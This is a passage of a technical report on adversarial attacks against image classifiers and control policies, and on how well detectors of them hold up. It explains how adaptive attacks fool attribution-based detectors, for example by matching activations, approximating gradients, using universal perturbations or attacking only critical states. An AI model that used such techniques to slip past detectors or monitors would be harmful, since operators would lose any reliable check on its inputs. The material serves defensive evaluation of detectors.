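5. Run each new photograph through both networks, and flag it if they name different people.

On VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, AmI detected an average of 94% of attacked images across seven attacks and wrongly flagged 9.91% of normal images. Feature squeezing, an established detector that compares a network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

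Carlini (2019) showed in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. His attack ignores the detector while it builds an image. It picks a wrong identity at random, finds a high-confidence adversarial example for the original network, and checks whether the second network gives the same wrong name. If not, it starts again. The attack always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts, without changing any pixel by more than 0.01. AmI therefore detected 0% of the final images, which is below its false-positive rate on normal images.

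The 94% and 0% figures can both be right. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would put that chance at about 2.7%, so AmI would have caught roughly 97% of individual attempts. That rate matters if the attacker has only one try, or has to test each image on the live system, setting off about two dozen alarms. An attacker with a private copy of AmI can discard the failures and submit only the image that works.

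In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) objected that Carlini had counted only missed attacks, and that the outcome depends on a hyperparameter, a setting the designer chooses. This setting, $\beta$, controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses. The code multiplies each witness's activation by

$$2.15-e^{-x/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the activation's height above the minimum, in standard deviations. At $x=3$, the multiplier is 1.20 for the default $\beta=60$ and 1.60 for $\beta=5$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the two networks differ more, so they disagree more often.

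With the default setting, Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the published results. AmI detected 19% and 40% of the images from two patch attacks, which paste a small pattern onto the photograph, instead of 97% and 98%. They matched the published rates only by tuning $\beta$ separately for each attack, to values between 8 and 19. A defender can't do this without knowing which attack is coming. They also used Carlini's code to make four images that escaped AmI at $\beta=60$, but AmI detected all four at $\beta=5$.

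Neither objection establishes that AmI is robust. Carlini's search stops once it finds an attack that the detector misses, because an attacker needs only one. The four images had evaded a detector with $\beta=60$, so it is unsurprising that a different detector caught them. To show that $\beta=5$ resists the attack, someone would have to repeat the search against that setting, and Ma and colleagues report no such test.

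The 2025 follow-up by Ma and Ye used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 perturbed images. They sorted the results by comparing the person's true identity with the answers of the two networks, which gives these counts:

| Original network | Second network | Result | $\beta=60$ | $\beta=5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Agrees | Not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Disagrees | Flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
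| Wrong | Agrees | Not flagged | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Disagrees | Flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

Ma and Ye report that AmI with $\beta=5$ detected every successful attack. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 perturbed images that the original network identified correctly, so it barely distinguished the two groups. Ma and Ye count these detections as false positives, though the rate for unperturbed photographs may be lower.

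It is also odd that 0.3% of the images fooled the original network in one column and 20% in the other, since the setting $\beta$ has no effect on that network. Ma and Ye conclude that AmI is a promising idea that depends too much on its settings. They add that results changed with the operating system and the software framework, though each of those comparisons involves at most four images.

### Steering the explanation along with the output

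Carlini found his images by trial and error, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) searched for such images directly in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. Their attack looks for a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the label the attacker wants and also makes the attribution method produce the map the attacker wants, usually the map of the unperturbed image.

They tried it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers and four attribution methods. The classifiers gave the attacker's label in 96% to 100% of cases, about as often as under ordinary PGD. They measured the overlap between each new map and the original by dividing the area that both highlight by the area that either highlights. The average overlap exceeded 0.5 for every method and 0.9 for one. They then added a third goal, evading feature squeezing. In one setting, feature squeezing's detection rate fell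 from 99% to 3.4%, and the maps stayed almost as close to the originals as before.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to a gap between prediction and interpretation. An attribution map describes only part of what the classifier does, so inputs with different labels can have nearly the same map, and the attacker looks for such an input.

SHAP values leave the attacker slightly less freedom. By the efficiency property, an attack that raises the cat output must also raise the sum of the attributions for "cat", so an attacked image of a car can't keep a car's signature. The attacker can instead aim for the signature of a normal cat, which the detector also accepts.

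The experiment did not include SHAP, although Zhang and colleagues say the attack extends to DeepLIFT, the method DeepSHAP is based on. It is also unclear whether the altered maps would get past a trained detector. An overlap of 0.5 may be enough to fool a person who glances at a map, but a detector could pick up smaller differences.

The attacks seldom transferred from one attribution method to another, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using several methods together. Baniecki and Biecek's (2023) survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, also describes averaging several explanations as a defence. However, the attacker in their example targeted only one of the methods, so the example gives little evidence of whether averaging works against an attacker who knows all of them.

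Most of the attacks in the survey instead distort the explanation while leaving the output unchanged. Against a detector, such an attack would cause false alarms on inputs the model handles correctly, and enough false alarms would give an operator reason to switch the detector off. Baniecki and Biecek also list attacks that change the data used to compute an explanation. For SHAP, this data includes the background set, so anyone who can tamper with that set can shift the signature of every input.

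### Gradients through SHAP

In their list of future work, Fidel and colleagues say that adapting an attack to their detector is not trivial, because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. Attacks such as PGD follow a gradient, so a non-differentiable step could stop them. An attacker can get around this problem in three ways.

The simplest attack avoids computing SHAP values. Fidel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 signatures depend only on the 64 activations of the last hidden layer, whose gradients can be computed by ordinary backpropagation. An attacker can therefore choose a normal photograph of a cat and perturb an image of a car until its 64 activations match the cat's. If they match exactly, the classifier's output and the signature are also the same, so the detector cannot tell the two images apart. The attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values to match the 64 activations, but Fidel and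 colleagues did not test whether a small enough perturbation exists.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) also used this kind of matching in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, against a detector by Roth and colleagues that flags an image if noise changes its raw scores in an unusual way. The reported detection rate was 71.4%. It fell to 17% when the attack matched the raw scores of a normal image from another class, and to 0% when the attack also took the noise into account.

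Tramèr and colleagues point out that an adaptive attacker can avoid both the high confidence typical of PGD and the closeness to the boundary typical of the Carlini-Wagner attack by aiming for the region between, where normal images lie. ML-LOO, which measures the spread of attributions, probably has the same weakness, since its detection rate varied so much with the confidence of the attack. Matching normal images is harder against networks trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training), so a SHAP detector might do better on such a network.

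A second way is to run the real computation forwards but use a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Zhang and colleagues had to do this for gradient maps, because in common networks the gradient is constant almost everywhere and so has no useful gradient of its own. They also approximated another of their four attribution methods, which runs an optimisation for each image. For both methods, the classifier gave the attacker's label in at least 96% of cases.

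Finally, the attacker can use many nearby inputs to estimate which direction to move the input, or use a black-box search that needs only scores or decisions. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network whose designers had deliberately made its gradients useless. With adversarial training added, its reported accuracy under attack was 50%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. DeepSHAP would slow such a search, since every query uses the whole background set, but an attacker working on stored images may have plenty of time.

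### What a fair adaptive test requires

Tramèr and colleagues used new attacks to defeat all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, even though almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Reporting an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

A common mistake in testing defences was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier one. Tramèr and colleagues instead identify the most important part of the new defence and write an objective that targets it. The objective must be consistent, so that a better score always means a stronger attack. An attack on a detector has to both produce the wrong output and stay below the alarm threshold, and an objective that rewards only one of these can improve without bringing the attack closer to success.

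The attack also has to run for long enough. One defence that combined several networks had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a second type of attack reduced it to zero.

An attack is probably faulty if it fails either of two easy checks. With no limit on the perturbation, it should always succeed, since it can replace the input entirely. If it is adaptive, it should do better than an attack that ignores the defence. An attack that passes both checks still doesn't prove the defence sound, because Tramèr and colleagues found no procedure that works against every defence, and a better attack may always turn up.

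### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, which gives a way to check detectors without a new attack. Let $f$ either label an input or reject it, and let $d$ measure the distance between inputs. Then $f$ is robust on a normal input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

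Now build a classifier $g$ that never rejects. Given a possibly attacked input $\hat x$, it returns $f$'s label if there is one. Otherwise it searches for an input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that $f$ accepts, and returns the label of $x'$. Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is close enough and $f$ accepts it. Whatever $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

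$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon .$$

Since $f$ accepts $x'$ and is robust up to $\epsilon$, it labels $x'$ correctly. So $g$ is robust at $\epsilon/2$, but it is far too slow to use because searching the neighbourhood of an input to a deep network is generally intractable.

The theorem is still useful for judging claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. If that were right, $g$ would have a robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

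Tramèr concedes that it is an open question whether a very slow classifier could be that good, but points to evidence that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computing power does, and $g$ needs no extra data. Results for methods with mathematical guarantees are also consistent with the theorem. One classifier has 39% guaranteed accuracy at an $L_\infty$ distance of 4/255, and a comparable detector has 37% at 8/255.

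One of the two detectors that passed the check uses attributions, but its claimed robust accuracy was only 30%, compared with 55% for the best classifier at half the distance. The other is by Roth and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. Passing therefore means only that a claim is not implausibly strong. The check also requires a false positive rate paired with a true positive rate at a known perturbation size, so it can't be applied to an AUC alone.

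### Continuous actions and detectors with memory

Tramèr's theorem is about classifiers. The extension below to continuous actions and detectors with memory is this report's own reasoning.

His proof never uses the fact that labels are discrete. It needs only a rule for which outputs are acceptable. Let $u^*(x)$ be the correct action for a normal observation $x$, such as a yaw rate of 0.3, and accept any action within a tolerance $\tau$ of it. Let $f$ be a policy that either outputs an action or rejects the observation. It is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and, for every $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ (including $x$ itself),

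$$f \text{ rejects } \hat x\quad\text{or}\quad |f(\hat x)-u^*(x)|\le\tau .$$

The policy $g$ uses the same search. If the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search succeeds because $x$ is within reach. Any accepted $x'$ it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the action at $x'$ is within $\tau$ of the correct one. This gives $g$ the same tolerance $\tau$ as the detector, but against perturbations half as large. For example, a detector that keeps yaw commands within 0.05 of the correct value against perturbations of size 0.02 yields a slow policy that does so against perturbations of size 0.01 and never rejects an input.

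The result matters only if the tolerance is tight. Suppose a policy acts correctly on normal observations, and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change its action by at most $2\epsilon$. A perturbation of 0.02 then changes the action by at most 0.04. If the tolerance is 0.05, the policy is already robust to such perturbations and needs no detector.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any other input within $\epsilon/2$ gets a different label. The result is weaker for continuous actions. Two acceptable actions can differ by $2\tau$, so the detector has to allow that much variation or it might reject normal observations. If it accepts an attacked observation $\hat x$, the action at the point halfway between $\hat x$ and $x$ is within $\tau$ of the correct one, and the action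 at $\hat x$ is within $2\tau$ of that, so the total error can reach $3\tau$. Detection and robust control are therefore not quite equivalent, but this doesn't affect the other direction, which casts doubt on strong detection claims.

A detector for a policy may also use earlier observations. For a fixed recording, one can treat the whole sequence as one long input and measure distance by the largest perturbation at any step. The proof still holds, except that $g$ also uses the history. A robust detector with memory therefore implies a robust policy with memory, but nothing about policies that see one observation at a time.

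In a control task, the actions also change the observations that follow. The argument still works at each step if $f$ is robust on the history so far. But $g$ may act slightly differently from $f$, and over many steps these differences can lead $g$ into situations where $f$ is not robust. So $f$ would have to be robust on every history that $g$ can reach, and a good average result for $f$ on its own trajectories is not enough.

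Acceptable errors can also add up. If a drone's yaw rate is off by 0.05 radians per second, always in the same direction, its heading is off by half a radian, or about 29 degrees, after ten seconds. An attacker could therefore spread the harm over a whole trajectory.

A detector with memory can also raise the alarm late, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that the detector rejects a harmful input immediately. A detector that lets ten bad commands through and flags the eleventh isn't robust in this sense, so its success would not imply a robust policy. Late detection could therefore be easier than robust control, although it is useful only if the commands it lets through do little damage.

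Checking for consistency over time does not stop an adaptive attacker on its own. One of the thirteen defences was a speech-recognition detector that transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The median distortion they needed rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536. But a detector for a policy has more to check, because a drone's next image has to fit the turn the drone has just made, while a recording doesn't depend on its transcript.

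## What counts as an adversarial input to a control policy

The extension of Tramèr's proof to continuous actions assumed a correct action and a tolerance around it, but both are hard to specify in practice. Unlike a classifier, a policy that outputs a yaw rate has no label to flip. Nearly every perturbation changes the command a little, most of these changes are harmless, and there may be several good ways around an obstacle. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of a successful attack, and their choice affects which inputs a detector should flag.

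### Three definitions

Let $x$ be the true observation, $\hat x$ the perturbed one, and $\pi(x)$ the action of a deterministic policy. Three replacements for the flipped label are in use:

1. **Action shift.** The action moves by more than a threshold: $\lVert\pi(\hat x)-\pi(x)\rVert>\tau$.
2. **Return loss.** The expected return falls by more than some amount $\eta$ when the attacker is active.
3. **Target reached.** The attacker picks a set of states $Z$, such as "within a metre of the wall", and drives the system into it with at least some probability $p$.

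Anyone who has both $x$ and $\hat x$ can check the action shift at a single step. The other two definitions apply to an attack over a whole episode, so they don't identify which of several hundred perturbed inputs caused the harm.

The action shift also treats the policy's own clean action as correct. If the policy is about to fly into a wall and a perturbation makes it turn away, the perturbation counts as a successful attack. The definition also depends on the choice of threshold $\tau$, which Hickling and colleagues set at 33% in their drone study. If the threshold is relative to the clean command, tiny changes near zero can exceed it. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 radians per second is a 100% change, while a much larger change from 0.6 to 0.75 is only 25%.

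### Three hard cases

Consider a drone that flies at 2 metres per second and receives 20 yaw commands per second, with $\tau=0.1$ radians per second.

In the first case, the drone is in open space and an attack changes its yaw command from 0 to 0.5 for two steps. This error is five times the threshold, but it turns the drone by only 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. The policy can steer back as soon as it gets a clean image.

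In the second case, the drone flies parallel to a wall one metre away, and the attack adds a steady 0.02 to the yaw command. If the policy would otherwise fly straight, the heading is off by $0.02t$ radians after $t$ seconds, and the drone has drifted about $0.02t^2$ metres sideways. It hits the wall after about seven seconds and 141 commands, each off by a fifth of the threshold. A policy that steers away from nearby walls might cancel the bias, so whether this perturbation causes a crash depends on the policy.

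In the third case, the attacker perturbs the image but the command stays within the threshold and the flight ends as it would have anyway. The simulated-lander study discussed later includes perturbations of this kind.

| Case | Action shift | Return loss | Target reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp turn in open space | Yes | No | No, unless the attacker wanted that heading |
| Steady bias, then collision | No | Yes, if a crash costs reward | Yes, if the wall was the target |
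| Perturbation without effect | No | No | No |

Return loss gives the most sensible results here, but they depend on how the return is computed. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash 141 steps ahead counts for 24% of its full penalty. With $\gamma=0.9$ it counts for less than a millionth, so the discounted return measured from the start of the attack would barely change in the second case. The undiscounted total for the episode avoids this problem.

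Return loss can also miss an attack that matters. An attacker might lure a delivery drone over a particular garden to take a photograph and then let it carry on. The parcel arrives a few seconds late and the return barely changes, but the attacker has the photograph. The third definition fits this attack, although a detector's designer seldom knows the target in advance.

The third case shows that a test needs two labels for each input, one for whether somebody altered it and one for whether the attack did harm. Researchers such as Fidel and colleagues needed only one label in their classifier experiments because they discarded failed attacks. A detector that flags a harmless perturbation has correctly found an altered input, but an operator who cares only about crashes would call it a false alarm. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which label was used.

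### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) make the return-loss definition precise in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) adds to the ordinary process a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The attacker $\nu$ picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from this set, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$. The environment still transitions from the true state $s$, so the attack does harm only through the agent's action.

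For a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is an ordinary decision process in which the "actions" are false observations. The value of a state under the strongest attack, $\tilde V$, satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big],$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each next state and $R$ is the reward. In words, the attacker shows whichever observation leads to the worst combination of immediate reward and future value. The harm is $V(s)-\tilde V(s)$, the value without an attack minus the value under the strongest one.

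A policy that performs well without an attacker can perform very badly with one. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the best ordinary policy earns nothing once an attacker shows it the wrong states, while a random policy still earns some reward because its actions don't depend on what it observes. They also prove that in some SA-MDPs no policy is best in every state, so a designer may have to accept a lower value in one state to protect the value in another.

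### What the bound says at realistic discount factors

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the harm:

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\cdot\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for a single step. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

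The bound connects the first two definitions, since it implies that an attack that can barely change the actions can barely reduce the value. It would justify using the action shift as a proxy for harm only if it were tight enough. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of the distance is $2(1+0.99/0.0001)=19{,}802$ times $R_{\max}$. The value of any state lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so no attack can reduce the value by more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound reaches that figure at a distance of $200/19{,}802$, or about 1%, and is uninformative at larger distances. With $\gamma=0.9$, it reaches the largest possible loss at a distance of 11%.

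The problem is worse for a deterministic policy with continuous actions, which puts all its probability on a single action. If a perturbation moves the yaw command from 0.300 to 0.301, the two distributions have no action in common and the distance between them is 1, the same as for a move from full left to full right. The bound is therefore uninformative for any perturbation that changes the action.

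Zhang and colleagues call the distance "malformed" here and avoid the problem by adding Gaussian noise to the action. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attack that moves the action by a small distance $d$, they put the total variation distance at about $0.8d/\sigma$, while the definition above gives about $0.4d/\sigma$. The distance now grows smoothly with the shift, but the useful range is still tiny. With $\sigma=0.1$ radians per second and $\gamma=0.99$, even the smaller estimate reaches 1% at a shift of about 0.0025 radians per second. The result also applies only to the noisy policy, not the deterministic one.

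The bound also has no converse, because a large change in the action need not cause a large loss. Zhang and colleagues' own experiments illustrate this. They attacked simulated walking robots whose policies were trained with PPO, a common method. One attack searches for the perturbation that changes the action most. Another estimates the value of each action and searches for the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. Both could change each normalised state variable by at most 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other robots.

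| Robot | Return without attack | Largest action change | Lowest estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, the attack that tries to change the action most reduces the return by 3%, while the value-guided attack reduces it by 80%. The first attack's search may not have found the largest possible change, but the gap is too wide to treat the size of the action change as a measure of harm. On the Humanoid, the two attacks do about equal damage, so the relationship between the two definitions also varies by environment.

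Returns also vary randomly between episodes, so measuring return loss takes many episodes with and without the attacker. On the Humanoid, random noise in the observations raised the average return from 5,271 to 5,648, but that increase is small next to the standard deviation of 1,074 between unattacked episodes. A single episode with a return of 4,300 would not be evidence of an attack. Percentages can also mislead. The strongest attack cut one Hopper policy's return by 41%, from 6.1 to 3.6, but training had already left that robot hardly able to move.

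Still, limiting the action shift is a useful aim in training, even though the bound that motivated it is far too loose to predict the result. When Zhang and colleagues penalised policies for changing their actions under perturbation, the return under the strongest attack they tried rose from 914 to 2,468 on Walker2d and from 884 to 6,074 on Humanoid.

### Timing and precomputed perturbations

An attacker doesn't have to perturb every observation. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) distinguishes attacks on every state, on every $N$th state, and on critical states, where the policy strongly prefers one action to the others. In Pong, the moment before the ball reaches the paddle is likely to be critical, but most of the ball's flight is not. Attacking only critical states gives a detector fewer perturbed inputs to find.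 It also makes the proportion of perturbed inputs flagged a poor measure of the detector's success, because the agent may lose the game if the detector misses a single one.

Real-time control also limits the attacker. At 60 images per second, a new image arrives every 17 milliseconds, which rules out attacks that need thousands of gradient steps. The Pong policy's input is the last four images, three of which are already in the agent's memory when the newest arrives. An attack that perturbs all four at once would also have to rewrite that memory, and Tekgul and Marchal point out that an attacker who could do so would not need subtle perturbations.

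A universal perturbation avoids both problems. The attacker uses recorded observations to compute, in advance, a pattern that changes the policy's preferred action in most of them, then adds that pattern to whatever the camera records. In one version, the pattern is identical for every image the policy holds in memory, so the attacker can add it to each new image and wait for the old ones to drop out. In three Atari games, universal perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 0.01 reduced the return by up to 100%, and Tekgul and Marchal report that the results carry over to two continuous-control tasks.

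Adding the pattern takes about 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for earlier fast attacks, but both times fit easily between two images. The greater advantage is that the attacker needn't see an observation before perturbing it. However, because the pattern never changes, a detector with memory could average many images to cancel out much of the moving scene and keep the pattern, although a dirty lens would also leave a constant mark.

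Timing also complicates the labels. If an attacker perturbs one image and the policy takes the last four images as input, the perturbed image is part of four consecutive inputs. An experiment that labels only the first of these as attacked would count correct alarms on the other three as false.

### Two recent attacks on camera-based control

Most early attacks on image-based policies targeted Atari games, which have discrete actions. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks policies that use camera images to control simulated robots with continuous actions. The attack is black-box and can change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255. The returns below are averages over ten random seeds. The PGD column shows a white-box attack with the same pixel limit.

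| Task | No attack | PGD | SEBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

PGD does less damage than SEBA on every task, even with access to the gradients, though the difference on Hopper Stand is negligible. This fits the Walker2d result above, because SEBA learns which perturbations reduce future reward, and that may help an attack more than the gradient of a single action does.

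A black-box attack can still require extensive access to the policy. Preparing SEBA took 160,000 steps in the environment and 800,000 queries to the policy. Two earlier attacks needed 4 million of each, but even SEBA's queries would take about 11 hours at 20 per second. That is feasible for an attacker who has a copy of the drone, but not for one who only watches it fly past. Once the preparation is complete, the attack makes no further queries.

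Huang and colleagues also tested a targeted version, meant to keep one component of the action within a chosen range. It succeeded in 91% to 99% of cases, compared with 37% to 77% for PGD. Each range covers a tenth of the possible values, but the comparison doesn't include the unattacked policy, which may already output values in that range fairly often. Controlling one component of an action is also easier than steering a robot to a chosen place, so these results are only partial evidence for success under the third definition.

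Huang and colleagues measure how visible the perturbations are with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the image features of two sets of pictures. A lower score means the perturbed images are closer to normal ones. SEBA scored 62, and the other attacks scored between 78 and 118. These scores don't show whether SEBA would evade detection, because images that are close by this measure can still produce unusual attributions or activations in the policy, and the main experiments include no detector.

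*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called AAT that uses earlier states, actions and perturbations to generate the next perturbation. In the Atari and robot tasks, the perturbation's $L_2$ norm is at most 1.5. The robot policies take four colour images as input, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size spread evenly over the input changes each value by about 0.005.

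In the Atari game Breakout, policies that scored 356 to 427 without an attack scored 6 to 8 under white-box AAT and 20 to 28 under a black-box version developed on substitute policies. Under FGSM, they scored 34 to 41 in the white-box setting and 118 to 130 in the black-box setting. The two attacks differed more in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute left the score at 18 or above, while AAT lowered it to between −16 and −19. Under white-box AAT, one continuous-control policy had average returns of 6 on Humanoid, 61 on Walker and 119 on Hopper, compared with 28, 128 and 138 under the black-box version.

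He and colleagues attribute AAT's strength to the correlation between successive perturbations. They compared it with a version that uses a standard attention mechanism, and AAT did more damage in all ten white-box comparisons on continuous tasks and in eight of the ten black-box ones. But both versions use past steps, so the comparison doesn't show that memory is the reason. In principle, memory should not matter if the policy has none and the attacker sees the full state. The attacker then faces an ordinary decision process, in which some memoryless strategy does as well as any other. Memory may still help when camera images show only part of the state, or it may make a good attack easier to learn. A detector therefore can't treat the absence of correlated perturbations as evidence that inputs are safe.

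He and colleagues also ran two detectors on 1,000 perturbed states from each attack. In Pong, the detectors caught 45% and 35% of the AAT states, compared with 83% and 77% of the FGSM states. An earlier attack that uses a generative network was about as hard to detect as AAT, at 43% and 34%. These rates cover only perturbed states. Without a false positive rate, 35% could mean that the detector is weakly useful or that it flags about a third of all inputs. He and colleagues also tested the detectors only on Atari games, so the results are little evidence of how well they would work in continuous control.

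### Attacks that leave the observation genuine

The attacks described so far alter what the policy observes. An attacker can instead alter the command after the policy has issued it. Suppose the policy commands a yaw rate of 0 and the motors receive 0.1 radians per second. A twentieth of a second later, the drone has turned by 0.005 radians and the camera records an unaltered, ordinary image from the new angle. A detector that examines one image at a time could not detect this attack. A detector that also receives the command could detect that the drone turned when it should have flown straight, and some methods described later are also meant to repair the corrupted command.

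A third option is to change the dynamics, for example by adding weight to the drone or making a floor slippery. Robust Markov decision processes model this by letting the agent see the true state but assuming the most harmful transition probabilities from a given set. Here too, each observation is genuine. A worn motor can have the same effect as sabotage, so a fall in return, or even a clear mismatch between command and movement, doesn't prove there was an attacker.

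The fourth option is to act through another agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to defeat fixed policies in two-player games between simulated robots. The attacker could query the victim's actions but could change its observations only by moving, since they included the positions of the opponent's joints. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the episodes, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner failed to get past.

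Return loss alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a defeat by a stronger player. To separate the two, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of the time, but won 99% of the time against the adversarial blocker. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. The adversary's strange behavior alone doesn't explain the result either, because opponents that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this game.

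The adversary also trained for only 20 million steps, compared with at least 680 million for the victim. Further training against this adversary protected the victim from it, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat the retrained victim.

The phrase "perturbed input" doesn't apply here, since there is no clean observation to compare with. But Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the victim's network activations from games with a normal opponent, and found that activations from games with the adversary were much less likely under that model. A detector based on how the policy processes an observation, such as an attribution detector, might therefore detect the attack even though the observation is real. To show that such a detector is useful, a test would have to include unfamiliar but harmless opponents, because the detector may flag any opponent that moves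 in a new way.

| Where the attacker acts | Observation altered? | What a detector of single observations could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor or image | Yes | The perturbation, if it makes the observation unusual |
| Action command | No | Only unusual situations that result |
| Dynamics | No | Only unusual situations that result |
| Another agent | No | Unusual behaviour by that agent |

The condition in the first row is serious because the attacker in the SA-MDP replaces the true state with another state, which may itself be normal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that relies on GPS. If the car is 10 metres from a wall and the receiver reports 10.5, the reading is false, but it is exactly what a working receiver would report half a metre further back. Neither the reading nor the policy's response to it is abnormal, so the attribution signature can't be abnormal either.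 Camera images are easier to check because most pixel perturbations produce pictures that no camera would take. When a policy receives only a short list of positions and speeds, false values can't be spotted this way, and the detector has to compare the reading with earlier readings, past commands or a second sensor.

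## What SHAP values say about a continuous action

A classifier's attributions explain the score of a label, but the designer of an attribution detector for a policy with continuous actions has to choose what the attributions should explain. For an actor-critic agent, they could explain the actor's command, the critic's estimate of the return, or the return the agent actually earns. A feature can have a large effect on one of these quantities and none on another.

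Researchers have not always distinguished explanations of an action from explanations of its consequences. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) notes that earlier studies applied the SHAP software sometimes to policies and sometimes to value functions, without a theory of what the results mean for an agent that acts repeatedly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or one action in one situation. A detector that judges each observation as it arrives needs explanations of single decisions, but these can explain either the action or its consequences.

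### The action, its predicted value and the return

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give each quantity its own version of $v(S)$, the function inside the Shapley formula. Let $x$ be the current observation, $S$ the set of known features, and $X$ a random state from among those the policy visits. For the action and for the critic's estimate $\hat V$ they use

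$$v_{\text{action}}(S)=\mathbb E[\mu(X)\mid X_S=x_S],\qquad v_{\text{value}}(S)=\mathbb E[\hat V(X)\mid X_S=x_S],$$

where $\mu$ is the policy's mean action. Both formulas average over the visited states that match the known features. For the return, $v(S)$ is the expected return from $x$ if the agent knows only the features in $S$ whenever it is in $x$, and sees everything elsewhere.

In their main example, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and says 10 miles, and the second points left and says 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would also have led to the destination by an equally long route. The results for the first junction are:

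| Quantity explained | Neither feature known | One or both known | Attribution of direction | Attribution of distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Actual return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

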